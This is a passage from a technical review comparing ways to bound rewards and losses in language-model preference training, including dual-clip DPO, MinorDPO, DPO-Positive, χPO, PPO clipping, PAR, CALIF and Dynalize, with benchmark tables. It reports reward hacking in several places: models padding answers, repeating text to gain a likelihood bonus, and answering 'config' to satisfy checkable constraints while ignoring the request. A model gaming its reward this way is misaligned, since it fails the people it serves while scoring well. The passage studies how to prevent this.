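Once the rejected term switches off, training on the preferred answer also makes the similar rejected answer more likely. Its reward climbs back over the bound, the term switches on again, and the two kinds of update alternate. If five updates in nine include the rejected term, the rejected answer stays level on average, while the preferred answer gains about 1.2 per update. In general, the average gain at the bound is:

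‖g⁺‖² − (g⁺·g⁻)² / ‖g⁻‖²

This quantity is never negative, so in this approximation the preferred answer can't keep falling once the rejected answer is held at its bound. But the calculation covers only one pair, and in real training, updates from other pairs also move both answers.

### What the bounds mean in probabilities

A small bound on the implicit reward can still allow a large change in an answer's probability. With β = 0.1, a reward of −1 corresponds to a log-ratio of −10, so a bound of 1 on the rejected side allows the rejected answer to become about 22,000 times less likely than under the reference model.

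Over a 200-token answer, that reduction lowers each token's probability by only about 5 per cent on average, but it nearly eliminates a one-token answer such as "No". The same bound is therefore far stricter per token for long answers than for short ones.

Chen and colleagues report using β = 0.1 with γ⁺ = 20 and γ⁻ = 10. By their formula, the rejected answer's term remains active until the log-ratio reaches −100, when the answer's probability has fallen by a factor of about 10⁴³. The preferred answer's term remains active until its log-probability has risen by 200. Log-probabilities can't exceed zero, so the term always stays active for an answer that starts above −200.

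These bounds allow a margin of 30 before the whole loss reaches zero. DPO has no such limit, but its gradient weight is below 0.01 at a margin of 5. Inside its bounds, the dual-clip loss therefore increases the margin more strongly than DPO does, and loose bounds can produce a wider margin. Clipping in this form helps mainly by decoupling the preferred answer from the rejected one, which requires a tight bound on the rejected side.

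### TSO's reward curves and ablation

The reward curves from TSO fit this account. Under DPO, the rejected answers' reward fell and pulled the preferred answers' reward down too. The dual-clip loss produced similar curves early in training, but the preferred answers' reward rose in the middle and later stages. Chen and colleagues attribute this rise to rejected answers reaching their smaller bound.

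The researchers also varied γ⁻. As they loosened the bound, both rewards generally ended lower and the margin grew, eventually passing DPO's.

To test the effect on quality, they trained a 66-billion-parameter model with each loss on what they describe as the same 10,000 pairs. GPT-4 models judged the answers on four benchmarks. AlignBench (in Chinese) and MT-Bench are scored out of 10, while AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard report win rates as percentages. The last four rows of the table come from another experiment in the same paper, using DPO without clipping. One run used all 30,000 pairs at once, and the other split them into thirds and updated the reference model after each third.

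| | AlignBench | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.08 | 6.99 | 17.51 | 15.40 |
| DPO, 10,000 pairs | 6.36 | 7.44 | 25.74 | 20.91 |
| Dual-clip, 10,000 pairs | 6.39 | 7.55 | 28.87 | 23.65 |
| DPO, 30,000 pairs | 6.36 | 7.44 | 25.74 | 20.91 |
| DPO in thirds, after the first | 6.23 | 7.60 | 26.00 | 21.59 |
| DPO in thirds, after the second | 6.42 | 7.38 | 28.52 | 21.45 |
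| DPO in thirds, after the last | 6.40 | 7.54 | 26.89 | 22.27 |

The dual-clip loss beat DPO on all four benchmarks, but the DPO results listed for 10,000 pairs are identical to those for 30,000. Two separate runs are unlikely to match to the last digit on every benchmark, so one of the labels is probably wrong. If the DPO model trained on 30,000 pairs, the clipped loss did better with a third of the data. Because the amount of DPO training data is uncertain, the comparison doesn't clearly isolate the effect of the loss.

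The first stage of the run in thirds can serve as a substitute baseline, since it appears to be plain DPO on 10,000 pairs. Compared with that stage, the model trained with the dual-clip loss scores 0.16 higher on AlignBench, 2.87 higher on AlpacaEval and 2.06 higher on Arena-Hard, but 0.05 lower on MT-Bench.

The gains are also small compared with the variation among the DPO models. The dual-clip scores on AlignBench and MT-Bench fall within the range of the DPO scores, and on AlpacaEval the lead over the best DPO model is 0.35 points. With 805 prompts in AlpacaEval and 500 in Arena-Hard, sampling error is roughly 1.5 to 2 points per score. The paper calls the AlpacaEval figure both a win rate and a length-controlled win rate. If it isn't length-controlled, longer answers could account for part of that gain. The paper therefore gives stronger evidence that dual clipping changes the reward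 curves than that it improves answers.

### MinorDPO: a limit on the push against the rejected answer

MinorDPO keeps DPO's loss but ignores any fall in the rejected answer's probability below its reference level. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness*, argue that a rejected answer is often just the worse of two, and that DPO punishes it too heavily. Their loss is:

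L = −log σ( r⁺ − max(0, r⁻) )

When r⁻ is below zero, the loss no longer depends on the rejected answer and can fall only if the preferred answer becomes more likely. Every reward starts at zero, so the clipping takes effect almost immediately. The model mostly learns the preferred answer, and it makes the rejected answer less likely only when learning the preferred one has made both more likely. For the rejected answer, the loss works like a dual-clip loss with γ⁻ = 0.

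Xie and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-7B-Chat on pairs of very similar mathematics solutions and tested it on GSM8K, using several values of β from 0.02 to 0.2 and two learning rates. DPO scored lowest in every setting, and MinorDPO scored highest in most. At the higher learning rate, DPO with β at 0.02 or 0.04 produced a model that repeated tokens and could not be scored. MinorDPO still worked at the higher rate, and the preferred answers' reward rose above zero instead of falling below it.

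Gradient entanglement should be worst when the preferred and rejected answers are similar, so this was a favourable test for MinorDPO. The researchers warn that its weaker penalty on rejected answers may leave a model undertrained on other data, and they suggest a higher learning rate to compensate.

### DPO-Positive: a penalty on the preferred answer's fall

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, protects the preferred answer directly. It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the preferred answer is less likely than under the reference model:

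L = −log σ( r⁺ − r⁻ − λ · max(0, −r⁺) )

If r⁺ is negative, the expression in brackets becomes (1 + λ)r⁺ − r⁻. With λ = 50, the preferred answer then gets 51 times the weight of the rejected one, which is enough to outweigh almost any entanglement. If r⁺ is zero or more, the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO, so nothing stops r⁻ from falling indefinitely.

Xie and colleagues also tested DPO-Positive, setting λ to 50. It did better than DPO, but at the higher learning rate and β = 0.02 it occasionally repeated tokens and its score dropped sharply. They conclude that λ needs tuning together with β and the learning rate, which is extra work that MinorDPO avoids.

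Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025) chose DPO-Positive for the 11-billion-parameter Polish model described in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, after trying DPO, PPO and three other methods. They trained on about 72,000 pairs with β = 0.05 and λ = 2.5. Their formula places λ outside β, so their setting is equivalent to λ = 50 in the formula above.

The Polish team chose DPO-Positive because DPO tends to make preferred answers less likely when the two answers differ little. They had also removed pairs whose quality scores were less than two points apart on a ten-point scale, which may have reduced the problem before they applied the new loss. They cite earlier studies for DPO-Positive's advantage over DPO and don't compare the two directly, so their work on Bielik shows that the method is practical but not how much it helps.

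### IPO: a target for the margin

In IPO's squared loss, the target margin is adjustable. Chen and colleagues, who used IPO as a baseline, write the loss as:

L = ( r⁺ − r⁻ − 1/(2τ) )²

With the paper's setting of τ = 0.2, the target margin is 2.5. If the margin exceeds that, training narrows it, whereas a clipped loss would stop widening it.

Unlike the other losses, IPO still controls only the gap between the two rewards. In the earlier example, training results A and B both had a margin of 5.2, but the preferred answer's reward was −0.8 in A and 0.5 in B.

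| Loss | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.0055 | 0.0055 |
| IPO, target 2.5 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Dual-clip, γ⁺ = 20, γ⁻ = 10 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Dual-clip, γ⁺ = 20, γ⁻ = 1 | 20.8 | 19.5 |
| MinorDPO | 1.17 | 0.47 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 50 | 34.8 | 0.0055 |

Values are comparable only within a row. The first three losses are the same for both results. With TSO's reported bounds, neither answer has reached its limit, so the dual-clip loss still depends only on the margin. A tighter bound on the rejected answer would give A and B different losses, as do MinorDPO and DPO-Positive. IPO would narrow the wide margin in A by making the rejected answer more likely and the preferred answer less likely, even though the preferred answer is already less likely than under the reference model.

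IPO's record on quality is mixed. In the 2024 experiments on summaries, it overoptimised less than DPO or SLiC. In the TSO experiments, it scored below DPO on all four benchmarks. For example, it scored 26.21 against DPO's 27.84 on AlpacaEval, and 17.40 against 19.40 on Arena-Hard.

### χPO: a limit on how far an answer can rise

None of these bounds controls where the lost probability goes, and answers that appear nowhere in the data may gain it. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, address this risk with a method called χPO. If z is the ratio π/π_ref for an answer, DPO's implicit reward is β log z. χPO uses β(z + log z) and also clips the margin:

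L = −log σ( clip[ β(z⁺ + log z⁺) − β(z⁻ + log z⁻) ] )

The clip keeps the margin between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible true reward. Huang and colleagues call the clip a secondary modification. The main change is the extra z, which comes from adding a χ² (chi-squared) divergence to the KL penalty. This divergence grows with the average of z over the model's own answers, so it becomes very large when the model strongly favours answers that the reference model rarely writes.

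The extra z makes the reward grow faster as an answer's probability rises. At β = 0.1, an answer that becomes ten times more likely gains 0.23 in reward under DPO and 1.13 under χPO, so the χPO model reaches a given margin with a much smaller increase in probability. For true rewards between 0 and R, the ideal χPO model provably raises no answer's probability by more than a factor of about 1 + R/β, ignoring constants, compared with exp(R/β) for DPO. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 for χPO and about 22,000 for DPO. Either method can still make an answer about 22,000 times less likely.

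An example from the paper shows why limiting increases helps. Two answers are so rare under the reference model that the training data may contain neither. The data then can't show which of them is good, and training may settle on the wrong one. The table applies the paper's formulas with β = 0.1 and reference probabilities for a dataset of ten pairs:

| | True reward | Estimated reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
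|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, decent answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| Rare, bad answer | 0 | 1 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| Rare, good answer | 1 | 0 | 5% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Remaining answer | 0 | 0 | 40% | under 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

DPO and χPO use the same mistaken estimates. DPO puts almost all the probability on the rare answer, whose estimate is wrongly the highest, and the common answer becomes less likely even though the data supports it. χPO makes the common answer more likely and performs better than the reference model.

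The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as judge. These are win rates in per cent, averaged over three runs:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χPO is much less sensitive to long training and a small β. At the standard setting, in the first row, the difference is well within the error margins. χPO also declined after four passes at β = 0.05, so the theoretical guarantee did not prevent overtraining there. The comparison tests the whole method against DPO, and most of the benefit probably comes from the extra z and not from the clip.

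### Ratio clipping in PPO and GRPO

PPO also uses clipping, but to limit a single update. So does Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant that samples several answers to a prompt and judges each against the group's average score. Both methods work with a ratio for each token, ρ = π/π_old, where π_old is the version of the model that wrote the current batch of answers. If A is the advantage, a measure of how much better an answer scored than expected, the objective to maximise is:

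min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

When ε = 0.2 and the advantage is positive, raising a token's probability more than 20 per cent above its value under π_old does not increase the objective any further. When the advantage is negative, the same is true of lowering the probability more than 20 per cent below that value.

The updated model generates the next batch and becomes the new π_old, so the clipping limit is now measured from it. A token that loses 20 per cent of its probability in each of 45 batches ends up more than 22,000 times less likely. DPO-type losses measure change against a reference model that stays fixed for the whole run, so a bound on that change limits the total. Ratio clipping also doesn't cap the reward model's score, which can keep rising from batch to batch. Capping that score requires a separate change to the reward.

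### Regions without a gradient

In both settings, clipping has the drawback that an example past the bound contributes nothing to training. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) criticise PPO and GRPO for this in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*. Clipping doesn't restrain updates inside the bounds or pull the model back once it is outside them. They blame this combination for unstable training and for reward hacking such as needlessly long answers.

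Their method, CFPO, replaces the clip with a quadratic penalty:

ρA − (|A| / 2ε) · (ρ − 1)²

The slope of this objective is A − (|A|/ε)(ρ − 1). The table compares it with the slope of the clipped objective for A = 1 and ε = 0.2:

| Ratio ρ | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped objective | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CFPO | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

CFPO slows down as the ratio approaches 1.2 and pushes back beyond it, much as IPO does around its target margin.

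In one experiment, Çağatan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B against a reward model. The baseline was a clipped method called RLOO, and they changed only the objective:

| | Before training | Clipped | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 3.52 | 18.17 | 17.08 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 5.22 | 7.25 | 11.26 |
| Arena-Hard | 6.5 | 21.8 | 20.1 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 59.59 | 47.00 | 55.64 |
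| Average of six general benchmarks | 60.3 | 53.1 | 57.7 |

The reward rose quickly with clipping, and the answers grew longer. CFPO raised the reward more slowly, kept answer length stable, and preserved more of the model's earlier abilities.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics, reusing each batch of answers up to 16 times. Most GRPO runs broke down at 8 uses. CFPO lasted longer and reached similar accuracy on MATH500, a harder mathematics test.

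These results are weaker evidence against clipping than they appear. CFPO restrains every update, including those inside the clipping bounds, so after the same number of steps its model is usually closer to the starting model. A clipped run that stopped earlier or used a lower learning rate might also have produced shorter answers and lost fewer abilities. Comparing the two methods at equal KL distance from the starting model would test this.

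The instability also depends on reusing data. With a single update per fresh batch, the ratio is 1 when the update is computed, so no token is past a bound and the two methods are identical. CFPO itself broke down at 16 uses of each batch with the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models. On GSM8K it scored below GRPO at those two sizes, partly because its models more often left answers unfinished or switched language.

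The bound in a preference loss is often meant to create a flat region, because once the model has learned a pair, further gradient updates mostly widen the margin. DPO has a nearly flat region even without a bound. Chen and colleagues plotted DPO's shared weight, which fell close to zero within the first third of training.

The criticism is stronger where a flat region covers mistakes. χPO clips in both directions, so a pair the model ranks badly wrong, with a margin below −2R, gets no correction. Similarly, if training on other pairs drives a rejected answer's probability far below its reference value, MinorDPO's loss does nothing to raise it. A quadratic penalty beyond the bound would raise that probability, but CFPO's experiments don't test one in a preference loss.

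## How are scores from a separate reward model kept in bounds?

A separate reward model scores each answer, and developers can change that score before reinforcement learning uses it, which researchers call reward shaping. The simplest version is a cap on the score, which limits how much reward an answer can receive. Clipping in a DPO-type loss instead limits how far an answer's probability can usefully move.

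### Why errors at high scores matter most

The best model under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), so the highest scores have the most influence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out the consequences for a faulty reward model. They measure an answer's true quality from 0 to 1, as the share of the starting model's answers that it beats. The faulty reward model gives out the same range of scores but assigns some of them to the wrong answers. If q(u) is the true quality of an answer with score u, the average quality after training is:

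∫₀¹ q(u) · exp(u/β) du / [β(exp(1/β) − 1)]

The table applies this formula to reward models that rank half of the answers backwards:

| β | Correct ranking | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

As β falls, the reward model's errors on poor answers stop mattering because the language model rarely writes those answers. Errors on the best answers make quality rise and then fall, as in the overoptimisation experiments.

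Reward models also have little chance to learn about excellent answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that these are, by definition, rare in samples from the model that developers want to improve. A stronger model can supply them, but the reward model may then learn the stronger model's superficial habits instead of what makes its answers good.

High scores can still be reliable. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 stored answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions all involved writing code. In one of them, picking the program that Eurus-RM-7B scored highest out of 32 gave accuracy 5.9 percentage points lower than picking the higher-scoring of two.

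Choosing among 32 answers is weaker optimisation than reinforcement learning, and Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating beyond the number of answers they tested. Their result is still a reason to check a reward model on the task at hand before assuming that its top scores are wrong.

### What a cap changes

Suppose two answers score 5 and 9, and β is 1. Without a cap, training to the optimum multiplies the probability of the higher-scoring answer relative to the other by about 55. With a cap at 5, scoring above 5 earns no extra reward, so the answers' relative probability stays as it was in the reference model.

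Capping the score reduces the gain from a trick such as padding but doesn't eliminate it. If the trick raises a mediocre answer's score from 3 to 9, the model gains 2 points under the cap instead of 6.

A cap also has no such effect on best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, as Gui and colleagues stress. Any strictly increasing transformation therefore leaves the method's choices unchanged, and a hard cap changes the order only by creating ties among scores at or above it.

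### History: log-sigmoid rewards, 2024

A hard cap treats an answer just below it very differently from one just above. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed a gradual alternative. They call an answer good if it would beat a reference answer to the same prompt, and use the log of that probability as the reward:

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

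In their example, one answer beats the reference 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by ten, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01. The smaller factor is safer because a learned reward model probably can't tell two such answers apart reliably.

For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt from the fine-tuned model and set r_ref to the estimated 85th percentile of those answers' scores. At the same KL distance, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward.

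### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), uses the probability itself, averaged over M reference answers:

r_PAR = (1/M) Σ σ(r − r_ref,m)

The reference answers come from the fine-tuned model as it was before reinforcement learning, so they are not standard answers. They stay fixed during training, so PAR measures improvement from the same point throughout.

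The table compares PAR with a hard cap at 5 and the log-sigmoid reward. For simplicity, there is one reference answer with a score of 0:

| Score | Hard cap | Log-sigmoid | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4 | −4.02 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.13 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.018 | 0.982 |
| 6 | 5 | −0.002 | 0.998 |
| 8 | 5 | −0.0003 | 0.9997 |

Going from 0 to 2 raises the PAR reward by 0.38, while going from 6 to 8 raises it by only 0.002. Unlike the other two, PAR also flattens at low scores, so the model gains little reward for turning a terrible answer into a merely bad one.

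Subtracting the reference score matters because the level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary and varies between prompts. If typical answers to a prompt score 6, a plain sigmoid maps them to 0.998, and an improvement of one point adds less than 0.002. Subtracting a reference score of 6 first raises that gain to 0.23.

A bounded reward also helps the critic, the network that PPO trains to predict future reward. Large scores produce large prediction errors, which can lead to erratic updates. Fu and colleagues found that the critic's loss was lower and steadier with PAR. Their theoretical support is weak because their bound on the variance of the predicted quantity, 1/(1 − γ)², is a million at their setting of γ = 0.999. A simpler and more useful argument is that a reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25.

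### How PAR compares with other methods

The main comparison used PPO to train a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback. DeepSeek-V3 judged the model's answers against those of the fine-tuned model it started from. These are PAR and four of its seven rivals:

| Method | What it does to the reward | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clip | Cuts scores off one standard deviation from the running mean | Moves with the mean |
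| Min-max | Rescales scores so that the lowest and highest so far become 0 and 1 | 1, for the highest score so far |
| WARM | Averages the weights of five reward models | None |
| Log-sigmoid | Described above | 0 |
| PAR | Described above | 1, approached gradually |

After one pass through the data, PAR's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was at least five percentage points higher than any other method's. Min-max and WARM ranked next, so Fu and colleagues trained those two and PAR for a second pass. During that pass, the win rates of min-max and WARM fell, while PAR's stayed high and fairly stable.

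Min-max scaling bounds the reward but never flattens out, so the highest scores always get the largest rewards. If the highest score so far rises from 4 to 8, the scale stretches and the 8 gets the full reward. Clipping around the running mean has a related weakness, because the limit rises as the model's scores rise. WARM may remove errors that differ between reward models, but errors common to all five remain after averaging.

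In other tests, removing either the sigmoid or the subtraction of the reference score from PAR gave much worse results. Win rates were similar with one to ten reference answers per prompt, so a single extra answer is enough.

Lower hard ceilings also reduced reward hacking, and raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward and raised the win rate. PAR's slope is at most a quarter, so it too strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward. But PAR had a higher win rate than the run with the larger KL coefficient at about the same reward, which suggests that it does more than strengthen the penalty.

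PAR slows the climb into unreliable scores but does not stop it. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's average estimate of the probability of beating the reference tracked the judged win rate up to about 0.8. Beyond that, the win rate dropped. At 0.8, the sigmoid's slope is still almost two-thirds of its maximum, so training still pushes the model strongly toward higher scores. Fu and colleagues leave open how soon the reward should flatten out.

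### Where PAR helps less

A second set of experiments used Anthropic's dialogue data, four base models and GPT-5-nano as judge. With PPO and raw scores, the win rate of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model fell to zero, and Llama 3.1 8B also collapsed. Both models remained stable with PAR. Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward.

GRPO gave less clear results:

| Win rate with GRPO | Raw score | PAR | DPO, for comparison |
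|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, end of training | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-4B, end of training | 0.84 | 0.81 | not given for this comparison |

On Llama, PAR reduced the decline but did not prevent it. One possible reason is that GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. For example, if three answers score 4, 6 and 8 points above the reference, PAR gives the last two almost equal rewards, 0.998 and 0.9997. GRPO then rescales these to advantages of 0.57 and 0.84, so the model still learns to favour the highest score.

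Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer during training, so the exact stopping point matters less. They also checked the judge, GPT-5-nano, by rating 200 PAR comparisons themselves. Two of the researchers put the win rate at 70.0 and 71.5 per cent, close to the judge's 68.5 per cent, although each agreed with it on only about three-quarters of individual comparisons.

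### A capped bonus that failed

A bound can fail completely if the reward favors the wrong answers. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied requests with added constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit. The reward was the share of constraints that an answer met, so it could never exceed 1. Models still learned to satisfy the constraints and neglect the request. Asked to explain some code without using any word more than five times, one trained model answered "config".

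This is not preference training, but the attempted remedy is a clear test of a cap. Yoon and colleagues reasoned that an answer that ignores the request should be improbable given the request alone. They therefore added a bonus for likelihood, where ℓ is the average log-likelihood per token under the frozen reference model, without the constraints in the prompt:

bonus = 0.1 · exp(ℓ), if the answer meets at least one constraint

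The bonus can't exceed 0.1. Even so, during training of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68 while GPT-5.6 Sol's quality rating, on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The model had learned to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Its answers more than tripled in length, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.71 to 0.18.

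The cap limited the size of the bonus, but more predictable text still always got a larger one, because the bonus reaches 0.1 only when every token is completely predictable. At the average log-likelihoods, the bonus rose from about 0.02 to 0.05, which is small compared with a constraint reward of up to 1. But the experiment used GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt, so when all the answers meet the same constraints, the constraint reward cancels and the bonus alone determines which answer the model learns from.

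### CALIF: a reward with a target range

The researchers' own method, Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following (CALIF), replaces the rising bonus with a target range. Before training, the model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. The average log-likelihoods of these answers, both measured without the constraints, become the lower bound ℓ₀ and the upper bound ℓ₁. If v is the constraint reward, the total is:

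- v, if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- v + 0.1, if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and v is above zero
- 0, if ℓ is above ℓ₁

When sampling happens to put ℓ₀ above ℓ₁, the bonus disappears, and answers above ℓ₁ still receive nothing. An invented prompt with bounds of −1.6 and −1.1 shows the difference between the two rewards for answers that meet every constraint:

| Average log-likelihood | −3.0 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
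| Capped bonus | 1.005 | 1.025 | 1.061 |
| CALIF | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0 |

The capped bonus ranks the most predictable answer first, and CALIF ranks it last. Within the target range, CALIF gives no extra credit for higher likelihood. Results on the benchmark IFBench show that both bounds are necessary:

| Reward, Qwen3-1.7B | Constraint score | Quality | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 |
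| Constraints only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 |
| Constraints and capped bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 |

In the last row, which has no upper bound, the bonus is flat above ℓ₀, as a capped reward is, but likelihood still drifted upward and quality fell. A flat reward doesn't push the model back towards the threshold, and it may even favour some drift, since answers well above the threshold are the least likely to miss the bonus.

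CALIF preserves quality but raises the constraint score less than training with the constraint reward alone. Across five model settings, the score rose by 7.7 points with CALIF and by 18.0 with the constraint reward alone. Average quality was 4.59 with CALIF and 2.96 without it. A stronger KL penalty was a worse compromise. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, a penalty large enough to keep quality at 3.98 left the constraint score at 23.00, barely above its starting value.

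The upper bound also assumes that the original model answers the plain request well. If it doesn't, CALIF could withhold reward from answers that are better and more predictable.

### Penalties that change during training

Increasing transformations such as PAR can't correct a wrong ranking, because an answer with a higher score still gets a higher reward. Baldo and colleagues change the ranking itself by subtracting penalties for specific bad habits. Their method, Dynalize, runs the following loop alongside training:

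1. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent answers with their reward scores. It looks for faults in answers that scored above the average for their prompt.
2. It describes any new fault as a rule that a judge can check on a single answer. The fault must appear in answers to at least two prompts, and each round adds at most one rule.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every new answer against the active rules.
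4. Rules that no sampled answer breaks in a given step drop off the list. They can return if the fault does.

With h_j equal to 1 if an answer breaks rule j and 0 otherwise, the reward is:

r = r_RM − 0.5 · Σ h_j

Suppose two answers score 1.3 and 1.0, but the first breaks one rule. Its reward falls to 0.8, and training now favours the second.

For counselling, the prompts came from 10,000 private conversation samples, and the reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. For creative writing, the researchers used 12,414 public story prompts and a public reward model. The table sets the declines seen earlier in ordinary training against the results with Dynalize:

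| | Reward model alone | Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling benchmark, peak | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling benchmark, final | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Counselling reward score, late in training | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Writing benchmark, peak | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Writing benchmark, final | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Writing reward score, late in training | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Dynalize produced better answers with lower reward scores. Quality still fell after its peak in both tasks, but by less than half as much as with the reward model alone. Unlike PAR, Dynalize also raised peak quality.

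The counselling run produced 20 rules against habits such as asking several questions at once or offering patients a list of options. Without penalties, more than 90 per cent of the final replies broke at least one of these rules, and about 60 per cent began with "Okay". That opening also became more common under Dynalize until a rule against it took effect.

GLM 5.2 wrote the rules and judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models judge the same counselling conversations, and Dynalize kept its lead. They didn't do this check for the writing results.

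The researchers also tried to repair the reward model directly. They built about 15,000 new pairs from the counselling run, each with a rule-breaking answer as the rejected one, and added them to the original set of roughly 30,000. The retrained reward model was 78.6 per cent accurate, compared with 78.5 before. When they trained a language model against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and most of the language model's bad habits were new.

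That result favours correcting the reward during training, but Dynalize can penalise a habit only after the habit has appeared in several answers. It also needs a judge to read every answer the model writes. The quality of the rules depends on how well GLM 5.2 identifies faults. Some of the counselling rules penalise explaining why an exercise works or reassuring a patient that it need not be done perfectly, both of which may be useful in some sessions.

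## What do adaptive coefficients change?

DPO uses the same β for every pair, although some preferences are obvious and others subtle, some labels are wrong, and some answers are unlike anything the model would write. Adaptive methods vary a coefficient by pair, batch or training step. Depending on the method, that coefficient is β, a weight on the loss, a target for the margin, or the label.

### Why one β fits badly

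Let h be the log-ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, so that the reward margin is βh. The gradient of DPO's loss with respect to h has the size β · σ(−βh), which measures how hard training pushes the two answers apart:

| h | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.027 | 0.012 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.038 | 0.003 | 0.00002 |

A larger β makes the training updates larger at first, but they shrink much sooner. Researchers usually call a large β conservative, which is accurate only once the gap between the preferred and rejected answers has widened.

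Reducing a pair's weight early suits an obvious pair, which the model soon learns to tell apart, but not a pair whose preferred answer starts out much less likely than the rejected one. In the earlier example, where β was 0.1 and the preferred answer's log-probability started 40 below the rejected one's, the weight falls to 0.018 by the time the two are equally likely. With β at 0.02, it falls only to 0.31.

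Mislabelled pairs and difficult pairs both tend to have small or negative margins, so the margin alone isn't enough to distinguish them. Training harder on low-margin pairs helps the model learn the difficult ones, but it also reinforces the labelling errors.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, showed how much the best β depends on the data. They took their "low gap" pairs unchanged from Anthropic's dialogue data. For the "high gap" pairs, they kept the preferred answers but replaced the rejected ones with the output of a small fine-tuned model. With a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate on low-gap data from 42 to 33 per cent, but a larger β helped on high-gap data. Because the replacement changed both the source and the quality of the rejected answers, the model may have learned to recognise the source, as it can in SPIN.

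### History: β-DPO, 2024

β-DPO sets β anew for each batch:

β_batch = β₀ · [1 + a(M̄ − M₀)]

M̄ is the batch's average reward margin, M₀ is a running average of that margin over recent batches, and a is a scaling factor. With β₀ = 0.1 and a = 0.6, a batch whose average margin is 0.5 above the running average gets a β of 0.13.

β-DPO's formula changes how strongly each batch affects training relative to the others, but it does not limit how large the margins grow overall. If all margins grow from 1 to 5, the running average grows with them and β returns to 0.1.

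The method also filters each batch. It keeps 80 per cent of the pairs and favours those with margins near the running average, so the most obvious pairs and the likeliest labelling errors drop out most often. On the dialogue data, with GPT-4 as judge, Wu and colleagues measured these win rates:

| | Pythia, 410 million parameters | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2 | 51.5 |
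| Dynamic β only | 27.2 | 55.2 |
| Filtering only | 29.0 | 53.4 |
| Both | 30.2 | 57.1 |

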